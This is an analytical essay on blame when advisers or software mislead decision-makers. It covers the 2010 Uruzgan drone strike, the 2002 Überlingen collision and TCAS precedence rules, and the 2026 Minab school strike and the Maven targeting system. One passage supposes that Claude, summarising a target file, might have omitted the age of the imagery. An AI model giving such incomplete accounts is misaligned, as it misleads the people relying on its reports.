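At 5.40 the screeners reported a man helping a child into a vehicle. At about the same time, the crew thought they saw a struggle in the back of the pick-up. Without asking the screeners, the pilot told the controller that the convoy might be using human shields.

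After 7.30 the pilot passed on the screeners' count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed they were about 12, again without checking, and the pilot answered "early teens". The screeners then revised their report, and the pilot radioed that there was only one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though nobody in this exchange had mentioned an armed child.

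The screeners in Florida therefore lost some of the information. The lead screener told McHale that she had changed "children" to "adolescents" after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13, though few people would call a seven-year-old an adolescent. Her team also missed the women in the vehicles.

The same reports had the opposite effect on a military lawyer watching the video at headquarters in Kandahar. He reasoned that, with such a poor picture, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be quite young.

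### A warning that stopped in Nevada

Shortly before 7 a.m., two F-15s flew over the convoy and it turned west, away from the direct route to Khod. The controller wondered whether the vehicles were trying to get around the team's flank or to avoid a fight. The pilot told him the crew could not tell yet.

The lead screener had been following the route on a digital map. At 7.10 she wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". The crew's intelligence coordinator replied that they might be flanking. She wrote back that they were too far from the troops for that, but he dismissed her message. The pilot never passed her assessment to the controller, and about ten minutes later he radioed that the road seemed to be heading back south.

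He told McHale that treating the convoy as a flanking force was the most conservative choice because it protected the troops. One of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, thought a conservative choice meant holding fire. A captain who hears that his advisers are being cautious needs to know whether they mean protecting the troops or holding fire.

### Who could order, approve or refuse the strike

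The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a later edition of the manual in force at the time, divides the decision among three parties. The ground commander has the final say over supporting fire in his area, including what to attack and when. The controller directs the aircraft and clears them to release weapons. The aircrew choose their tactics within any limits the controller sets. All of them must make every effort to identify civilians before anyone fires.

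| Party | What they could see | What they heard from others | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners in Florida | The drone video and digital maps | The crew's replies in the chat room, but not the crew's radio calls to the controller | How to describe the people and vehicles |
| Drone crew in Nevada | The drone video | The screeners' messages and the captain's intentions | What to tell the controller |
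| Captain and controller at Khod | The village, but not the convoy | The crew's reports, intercepted radio talk and reports from checkpoints | The captain: whether and when to attack. The controller: whether to clear the aircraft to fire |
| Helicopter crews | The convoy, once they moved in to attack | That Taliban fighters were closing in on the troops | How to attack, and whether to stop |
| Headquarters in Kandahar | The drone video and digital maps | The captain's reports, the screeners' messages and, after 8 a.m., legal advice | Whether to overrule the captain |

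The captain's authority to attack depended on how he classified the convoy. He needed approval from higher command to kill a senior Taliban leader on the target list, but not to attack an imminent threat to his troops. The controller told McHale that he would have refused to clear the helicopters to kill a listed leader without that approval. He thought the captain believed such a leader was in the convoy, which the captain denied. But the captain had also judged the convoy an imminent threat, and the controller considered that sufficient grounds to clear the attack.

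Close air support is meant for targets near friendly troops, although the manual sets no maximum distance. Brady (2020), a US major, criticises using its procedures against distant targets, such as a convoy 40 km from the nearest friendly forces. In Uruzgan, these procedures left the decision to a captain who could not see the target, while better-informed officers at Kandahar assumed he was still waiting.

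Aircrews can refuse to attack, and according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, any participant can stop an attack under way by calling "abort". But the helicopter crews had little reason to do either. The captain had asked for air cover as a precaution, under the informal label "AirTIC". By the time the request reached the crews' base, it had become a "TIC" ("troops in contact"), which means that a unit is already exchanging fire. The crews took off believing that up to 50 Taliban were moving against a team they knew well. The duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order would not have helped either, because the order looked lawful given what the crews believed.

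The captain had insisted on helicopters rather than jets because helicopter crews can fly low and identify people more easily. But the controller kept the helicopters out of earshot to avoid alerting the convoy, so the crews had little chance to look at it before they attacked.

### What headquarters failed to pass on

The special operations headquarters at Kandahar had most of the facts the captain lacked, but the officer in charge overnight was poorly prepared. He had been in the post for three weeks, and his commander described him as "barely adequate". He acknowledged the captain's reports with "Roger, Copy", but offered no analysis and did not wake his superiors.

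At 8.20 Colonel Gus Benton, the next commander up the chain, called from Bagram to press for a strike. He thought the convoy was approaching Khod, but had not checked a map. Someone at Kandahar measured the distance between the vehicles and the troops at 12.8 km. The lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, advised that there were insufficient grounds for an air strike, because the convoy was moving away, he had seen no hostile act or intent, and there were probably children aboard. He later told McHale's team, however, that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.

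Headquarters decided to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them, but the captain didn't know this. His main radio was probably off to save its batteries. To reach him, headquarters would have had to send a chat message to the drone crew, who would have radioed the controller to ask the captain to turn on his satellite phone.

Meanwhile the captain had decided the Taliban were surrounding him. A newly intercepted message called fighters together, checkpoints reported that women and children were leaving nearby villages, and he could hear heavy machine guns to the south. He thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but the lieutenant leading the helicopters estimated a couple of hours or more. The captain says he told headquarters between 8.20 and 8.30 that he was about to attack. McHale's team could not check this, because their transcripts of his reports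 stopped at 6.50. The day officer at Kandahar insisted that headquarters would have stopped the attack if it had known.

The helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), they stopped firing when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. By then the convoy was about 15 km from Khod, nearly three times as far as when the Americans first noticed it.

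### Findings and punishments

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) summarises McHale's conclusions. The captain had shown "tactical patience" by letting the situation develop for hours, but he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going. The drone crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to analyse the situation or give the captain the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

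The US Army Special Operations Command had suggested that contractors might avoid definite statements for fear of liability, but McHale found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had "negatively influenced the engagement". That seems too generous, since they reported no women and replaced "children" with a vaguer word. However, the lead screener was right about the convoy's direction and reported it twice.

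The command posts also waited 12 hours before reporting likely civilian casualties. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that the special operations headquarters initially refused to report them, even though the drone's video showed women and children at the scene.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and American forces, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and gave two junior officers milder letters of admonishment. The Los Angeles Times notes that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. The drone crew belonged to the Air Force, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate them. The Air Force chief of staff acknowledged that "mistakes were made", according to a U.S. Air Force statement (2010).

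### Should the advisers or the commanders take the blame?

The case against the drone crew is that they controlled most of what the captain knew about the convoy. They treated almost everything the passengers did as a sign of guilt. The camera operator took the passengers' stop for dawn prayers as evidence that they were Taliban. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left the weapons in the vehicles. The crew also wanted a strike and talked about it eagerly while they watched. The captain waited hours for better information, but the crew withheld the screeners' most useful assessment.

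On this view, the captain largely fails to meet the knowledge condition for blame, because he had no direct contact with the screeners and did not know that they disagreed with the crew. Blaming him alone would make him a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for the failure of a system he had little control over.

But the captain had some of the information that should have made him hesitate. According to the Los Angeles Times, McHale found that the crew led the captain to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, yet the transcript shows that the pilot told the controller about possible children at least twice. The pilot had also admitted that he could not tell whether the convoy was flanking or leaving. The captain had used a satellite phone several times that morning to ask for helicopters, and he could have used it to ask Kandahar how far away the vehicles were and whether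 anyone there thought they were leaving.

The captain's failure to ask is easier to understand because he feared being surrounded. The officers at headquarters did not have that excuse, and they had the video, the maps, the reports of children and eventually a lawyer's advice against a strike. They also had the authority to stop the captain, and they were responsible for putting an inexperienced officer in charge during the most dangerous hours of the night. They probably deserve more blame than the captain, and at least as much as the drone crew, who misled him but could not overrule him.

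Better knowledge of the rules might not have prevented the strike. Holder (2022), in *Compliance trap*, uses the case to challenge the idea that making armed forces comply with existing law is the key to protecting civilians. Many of those involved did ask whether the convoy was an imminent threat, but they reached different answers, partly because they had different ideas of where it was going and how soon it could reach Khod.

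A simpler safeguard would have been to require the pilot to pass on any disagreement in the screener's own words. "Too far away from blue forces to be flanking" takes a few seconds to say over the radio, and it would have given the captain a reason to call Kandahar before he ordered the attack.

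## The Überlingen collision of 2002: a pilot given two opposite instructions

Unlike the captain in Uruzgan, who never learned that his advisers disagreed, the crew of a Russian airliner heard opposite instructions within seconds of each other. On the night of 1 July 2002, over southern Germany, an air traffic controller told them to descend and a device in their cockpit instructed them to climb. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo plane near Überlingen. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, most of them children.

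### What TCAS measures and what it leaves out

The device was a *traffic alert and collision avoidance system* (TCAS), meant as a last defence when controllers and pilots have failed to keep aircraft apart. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains how it works.

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers queries with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS queries the transponders nearby. It uses the time each reply takes to calculate the other aircraft's distance, and a directional antenna to find its direction. Every second, it recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. At cruising height, a *traffic advisory* ("traffic, traffic") sounds 48 seconds before that point, and the pilots start looking for the other aircraft. If the paths still conflict at 35 seconds, a *resolution advisory* follows ("climb, climb"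 or "descend, descend"). The calculation assumes that the pilots will respond within five seconds.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. At Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet below the airliner, so its crew got the instruction to descend.

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. It also has no connection to the ground, so it doesn't account for what a controller has just told either crew. The equipment could have sent each resolution advisory to the controller's centre automatically, but nobody had activated that link, so he would learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

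### The last minute

The airliner, a Tupolev, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. The cargo plane, a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. Peter Nielsen, who worked in Zurich for the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide, was responsible for both planes. The table is based on the timeline in the BFU's appendices.

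| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" sounds | "Traffic, traffic" sounds |
| 43 | Nielsen tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic | The crew fly level, on the same radio frequency |
| 36 | "Climb, climb" sounds just as the pilot starts to descend | "Descend, descend" sounds, and the crew obey |
| 29 | Nielsen repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | The crew continue to descend |
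| 22 | The crew continue to descend | "Increase descent" sounds |
| 13 | The crew continue to descend | The crew report a "TCAS descent", but Nielsen does not hear it |
| 8 | "Increase climb" sounds | The crew continue to descend |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. An instructor, who was in command, was supervising the pilot flying. A copilot with no duties on this flight sat behind them. When the climb instruction sounded, the copilot pointed it out. The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning Nielsen. The copilot asked whether they should descend, and Nielsen's second call ended the discussion. The copilot pointed out the climb instruction again eight seconds before the collision.

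Nielsen also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left, and that it was at 36,000 feet, when it had already dropped about 400 feet. The second error was not his fault, because his radar display refreshed only every 12 seconds and did not yet show the descent.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed Nielsen's instruction and the other followed TCAS. Either alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that Nielsen's instruction, although late, would have worked if TCAS had not intervened. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them.

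TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite of what it advised. But the version in use required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically, and these two were descending at almost the same altitude. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. Eurocontrol found that it would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

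### Which adviser the crew were supposed to obey

The Tupolev's crew heard the TCAS instruction to climb and discussed it, but they had no clear rule on which adviser to follow. Their airline's flight manual described keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. But another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS instruction, and a table called the climb instruction a recommendation.

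The international rules were not much better. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as assisting pilots, who could still use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. ICAO did warn that flying against a TCAS instruction could bring the aircraft closer together, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The BFU thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller's instructions had priority.

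The Boeing's pilots had clearer instructions and had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Tupolev's crew had passed a theory course and trained in a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, so the crew had little experience of using it.

The instructor broke the manual's ban on flying against TCAS, but he has a partial excuse. The same manual also contained an instruction to rely on the controller, who sounded certain, had radar, and had mentioned the traffic before TCAS issued the climb instruction. The instructor had about half a minute to notice the contradiction, while the people who published the rules had years to do so.

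In its dissent to the report, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew could also have prevented the collision, because they could hear Nielsen telling the Tupolev to descend. That is too much to expect of them, because Nielsen's first call ended just as their own alarm sounded and did not give the Tupolev's position. If they had climbed on a guess and the Tupolev's crew had then obeyed TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing.

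### A controller without his usual safeguards

Nielsen would have had to give his instruction a minute earlier to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He did not notice the conflict in time, although both aircraft were on his screen.

A second controller had gone to rest about 20 minutes before the collision. Zurich's controllers had shared night shifts this way for years, and their managers knew and tolerated it. Nielsen was therefore covering several jobs when a delayed Airbus needed guidance into the nearby Friedrichshafen airport. He had to roll his chair between two workstations with different radio frequencies and screens at different scales. He was dealing with the Airbus when the Boeing reported its descent.

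Technicians were also changing the computer systems that night. Their work switched off the visual warning of conflicts between aircraft and the direct telephone lines to other control centres. The backup telephone then failed, and Nielsen tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an automatic warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him. An alarm sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

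A coordinator and a system manager were on duty for the technical work and could have helped Nielsen, but nobody had told him what they were there to do. Skyguide's own conditions for leaving one controller in charge of a sector required the visual warning and the communication systems to be working. They were not all working that night, so the company should not have left him alone.

The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Russian crew's descent against their TCAS instruction as the immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and Skyguide's tolerance of having only one controller working at night as systemic causes. Swissinfo's headline, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, mentioned only the individuals, but the article's first sentence also blamed Skyguide. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*,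 Skyguide was the most widely criticised and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

### The convictions of Skyguide's managers

Nielsen never stood trial. In 2004 a Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him.

Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. All eight denied responsibility, according to Swissinfo's *Charges brought against Skyguide staff* (2006). In September 2007 the district court at Bülach, near Zurich, gave three managers suspended sentences of 12 months. It also convicted the man in charge of the maintenance work and fined him 13,500 francs. Deutsche Welle's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds that he got 90 days in jail, but this probably misreports a Swiss fine set in daily units, since 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500. The Independent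 reported that the court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been on his break.

The managers largely blamed Nielsen and said they had no reason to think that leaving one controller on duty at night was dangerous. According to Reuters (2007), the judge answered that a ban on coffee breaks would have prevented the accident, and that all three had the authority to keep two controllers at work. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* quotes him as saying that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else might have prevented the disaster. This is close to Kiener's view that several people can each have to answer for a whole accident.

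The managers were trying to make Nielsen a moral crumple zone, and the court rejected this because of what they knew. They had not known about the two aircraft, but they had known about the night shifts for years and could have changed them at any time.

A court in Konstanz had already ruled in 2006 that Germany was liable to the Russian airline because the country had not lawfully delegated control of its airspace to Skyguide. None of the people prosecuted had written the contradictory rules on TCAS.

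### The near miss over Japan in January 2001

Those rules had nearly caused a worse disaster 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard were converging near Yaizu, south-west of Tokyo. A trainee controller, Hideki Hachitani, meant to tell Flight 958 to descend but told Flight 907, a Boeing 747, instead. TCAS then instructed 907 to climb and 958 to descend. The captain of 907 followed the controller and the crew of 958 followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Hachitani's supervisor, Yasuko Momii, tried to intervene but used the number of a flight that did not exist. The captain of 907 avoided a collision at the last moment with a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people on his aircraft.

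Japanese prosecutors charged the two controllers, but not the captain. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2006, an appeal court convicted them in 2008 and gave them suspended prison sentences, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. It held that the captain's decision to keep descending did not break the link between the controller's mistake and the injuries, because that mistake had strongly influenced him.

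The Swiss court convicted managers and acquitted the surviving controller, whereas Japanese courts convicted only controllers. Part of the explanation is that Hachitani had a supervisor beside him and made a plain error, while Nielsen's employer had left him alone with equipment missing. But in both cases a pilot had to choose between conflicting instructions without a clear rule about which to follow. If the rule had been clear in 2001 and the captain had followed it, Hachitani's error would probably have been harmless.

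### The rule since 2003

ICAO changed its procedures in late 2003. A pilot must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory, and must tell the controller about it as soon as the workload permits.

Once the pilot reports the advisory or leaves the assigned course or height to follow it, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. After a report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path, but can still pass on traffic information. The controller's responsibility resumes when he acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or when the crew accept a new one.

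Much of the part of this rule that covers controllers already existed in 2002. As it was worded, Nielsen stopped being responsible for separating the two aircraft when the Boeing began its TCAS descent. He did not know this, and a few seconds later he repeated his instruction to the Tupolev. Someone relieved of responsibility in this way may keep giving orders until he is told, so the present rule requires the pilot to disregard them.

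### When one adviser should take precedence

The rule works for TCAS partly because the task is narrow. The system only has to determine whether each aircraft should climb or descend to avoid the other in the next half-minute, and nearly every relevant fact is a distance, a height or a speed. The reservoir software had a broader task, and a rule that the engineer must always follow it would have required her to open the gate even with the contractors' permit in her hand.

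TCAS also measures those facts better than the pilots can. The BFU found that the crews could not have judged each other's height and path by eye in the dark, and that pilots have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The designers also limited TCAS where its advice could be dangerous. Close to the ground it stops issuing instructions to climb or descend, and the Tupolev's manual gave the ground-collision alarm priority over it. In Uruzgan, by contrast, the drone's video was too poor for anyone to identify the passengers reliably. Giving the screeners the final word would have kept their warning about the convoy's direction, but also their mistaken report that there were no women.

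The third condition is that both crews receive matching instructions and follow them. Ignoring most advice, such as a doctor's recommendation, does not make it dangerous for others to follow, but a pilot who ignores TCAS can turn the other crew's correct response into a collision. So even a pilot with good judgement should not decide case by case whether to trust TCAS.

A rule of precedence also changes who is to blame when the advice is wrong. The US aviation regulator's 2001 guidance, which the BFU quotes, warned that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". A crew that obeys a faulty instruction has a good defence, much as some traffic laws protect a driver while an automated system is driving. Responsibility then falls more heavily on the people who design, test and approve the system, because they have told pilots not to rely on their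 own judgement. They were slow to correct the weakness that Überlingen exposed, and Europe did not require existing airliners to have the improved reversal logic until December 2015.

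## The Minab school strike of 2026: targeting staff and the Maven Smart System

Some of the staff who prepared the American attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, expected their software to warn them about old intelligence. The company that supplied the software says that warning them was not its responsibility. This uncertainty differs from the one before the Überlingen collision, when the rules left pilots unsure which of two advisers to obey.

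On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults. The article says no other American targeting error this century has killed so many children.

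Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation report. Some of Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the investigation and should know what it found. But they chose what to pass on, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the report.

### From raw intelligence to an approved strike

Armed forces call the steps from finding a target to attacking it the *kill chain*. In the American version, intelligence analysts study possible targets and record what they find. Targeting staff choose among those targets and match them to weapons. Lawyers and commanders review the choices, a commander approves the strike, and a crew launches it.

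Staff use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, between the first of these steps and the final reviews. Its provider is the American company Palantir. The deployer in this case was US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East.

Maven combines more than 150 sources of data in one display. Air Force Times reports that these include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and that the software classifies targets, recommends weapons and produces strike plans. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff decide how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions required. Staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but they did much of this work in several minutes before the attack on Iran.

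Maven seems to have processed the data on the Minab site correctly. Staff entered the site with other potential targets, under an old record that listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Centcom had made the Guard's navy a high priority, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The recommendation was reasonable given that record and those priorities, just as opening the spillway gate was reasonable given the reservoir software's data.

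Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, has said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information but that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing published so far contradicts him. But final authority does little to prevent a mistaken strike if the commander relies on the same wrong record as the software.

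Maven also uses Claude, a language model developed by Anthropic. Albergotti describes its role as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account says whether Claude processed anything about the Minab site. If it did summarise the file, the summary could have been faithful to the file and still described a naval base. It could also have left out the age of the images, which a careful reader of the full file might have noticed. Only the system's logs could show whether either happened.

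### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Guard base. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it lay within the same walled compound as the base, but had been fenced off and converted over a decade before the strike. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others were local children.

American records did not keep up with these changes. In the table, the satellite evidence comes from reporting by the Los Angeles Times and from Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The history of the file comes from an earlier Bloomberg report, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

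| Date | At the site | In American intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base form one compound | Analysts have classified the site as a Guard facility, on a date not made public |
| 2016–2017 | A fence, walls and separate entrances divide the building from the base | The targeting database does not change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from space | The targeting database does not change |
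| 2019 | The building is in use as a school | An analyst notes the changes in a tool that has no link to the targeting database |
| 2019–2026 | The school operates openly | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the database |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school | The database still lists a Guard facility |

The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on information entered by hand. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for target lists and *no-strike lists*, which name places that forces must not attack.

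The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst who thought the building looked like a school told one other person. At least two of the systems analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB, so the note did not reach the people who built the target list.

Keeping every target record current is a large job. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff set out to update the records of several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. In Iran, analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes some sense, because a missile launcher can move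 overnight. But a building's use can change too, and the older its record gets, the more likely this becomes.

### The checks before the strike

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand left less time to finalise the target list. Several checks could still have caught the mistake.

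Under American doctrine, commanders can choose to have officials test the intelligence behind a target, a process called *target vetting*. The officials review any new images and any disagreement among analysts about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this step for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, so officials either did not vet the Minab site or vetted it without noticing that its record was old.

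A civilian-harm team could also have looked at the site. After an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up a staff to map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams. Centcom's team shrank from 10 people to one, although Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few of the posts.

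No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. The review was routine but not compulsory, and nobody knows whether it would have exposed the error. It seems well suited to finding a school, though, since it included mapping nearby civilians.

The account from CNN's sources is harder on the commanders. In July, three people familiar with the decisions said that the Pentagon's own systems had carried warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was years old and needed checking, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to a later CNN story carried by the broadcaster KEYT. If this is right, the staff could have learned from their own records that the intelligence was out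 of date, without the help of a sophisticated program.

### Who was supposed to notice the old intelligence?

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a proposed target. The officials could not explain where this expectation came from. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

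The officials and Palantir can both be right, because people can rely on a check that the supplier never promised. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They also said it was not uncommon for users of such tools to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

If a targeting officer believes that Maven flags old records, the absence of a flag looks like evidence that a record is recent, and he may skip a check he would have made with paper files. The reservoir engineer faced the same difficulty when her screen read "downstream check: clear".

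Whether the belief excuses him depends on how he came by it. If a Palantir trainer told him that Maven would catch inconsistencies, the company would bear much of the responsibility, whatever the contract stated. If Centcom's own instructors told him so without asking Palantir, the responsibility would be mainly theirs. But if his training made clear that Maven did not check the age of its data, he has a poor excuse. He may also have been told nothing and trusted Maven on this because it had been reliable at other tasks. That would be a form of automation bias, which any organisation deploying such a system should plan for.

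CNN's report also raises the question of whether Maven showed its users any warnings about old records that the databases carried. If it did, staff got the flag they expected, and somebody overrode it. If Maven imported the records without the warnings, the fault would lie in the connection between the two systems, and investigators would need to establish who designed that connection. Aydogan's summary places the warnings in the Pentagon's "target-development platform" but doesn't make clear whether this means Maven.

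After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. So what the staff expected was possible, but this does not show that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, because accepting it would discourage repairs.

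In Albergotti's article, which Semafor published on 18 March, sources including former military officials instead blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. The sources said these people had missed subtle changes in the images and publicly available information about the school, or had failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. A week earlier, The New York Times had reported that officials thought human error was the more likely cause.

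Later reporting supports much of this. The false classification was a human error that predated Maven's use in the war, and an analyst's correction never reached the database. But Albergotti was explaining how the error entered the system, while the investigators were also asking why nobody caught it before the strike. Overreliance on Maven may help answer that question. Relying too much on a program is something humans do, so it is misleading to frame the cause as "humans, not AI".

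His claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is also speculative. A program that compares old and new images might well have detected the wall and the football pitch. He reports that the military had computer vision for this purpose, but that reviewers would normally request it only after noticing something odd themselves. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned in the same article about people "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

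### The UN finding and the unpublished American report

By October, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times. The finding covered the Minab strike and one at Lamerd the same day that killed 22 people. According to the Los Angeles Times, the mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, as the law of war requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

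Carelessness alone is rarely a war crime, so those last words suggest that the mission thought someone had knowingly run the risk, which fits CNN's account of the ignored warnings. But "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding concerns a state, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular officer knew. The report is not binding, and a trial at the International Criminal Court is unlikely because neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

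The legal analysis site Just Security notes that the attack could have looked proportionate to an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility. The main issue is whether the officer took adequate precautions before forming that belief.

The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. When Bloomberg asked about the strike, a senior administration official replied, "The United States does not target civilians." That does not answer the mission's charge, since an attack can be indiscriminate even if nobody intends to hit civilians. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was unsure who was responsible, and then promised to accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV. In July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

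Within a week, the US military had completed the first two stages of a routine damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Cooper ordered an investigation and chose an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The findings reached Centcom in April.

By early July, the Pentagon had still not ordered the third stage of the assessment, a full review of the intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation took its place, and that the later delay reflected failures that went back years. Another CNN source said both reviews could have run at the same time. The sources also complained that Centcom had shared what it learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still attacking Iran and could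 have used the information.

Cooper told members of Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked him why the United States had not accepted responsibility. Smith said earlier mistakes had been "quickly acknowledged" even when investigators had more work to do, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. The Uruzgan case supports his point, since the American command published a summary of its findings within the year and reprimanded four officers.

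In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report at least until after the November midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to force its release. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days from the report's completion to send it to the Armed Services Committee. Bloomberg's sources described the investigation as nearly complete, but the Pentagon says it is still under way. The Pentagon could therefore delay the deadline by not declaring the report finished.

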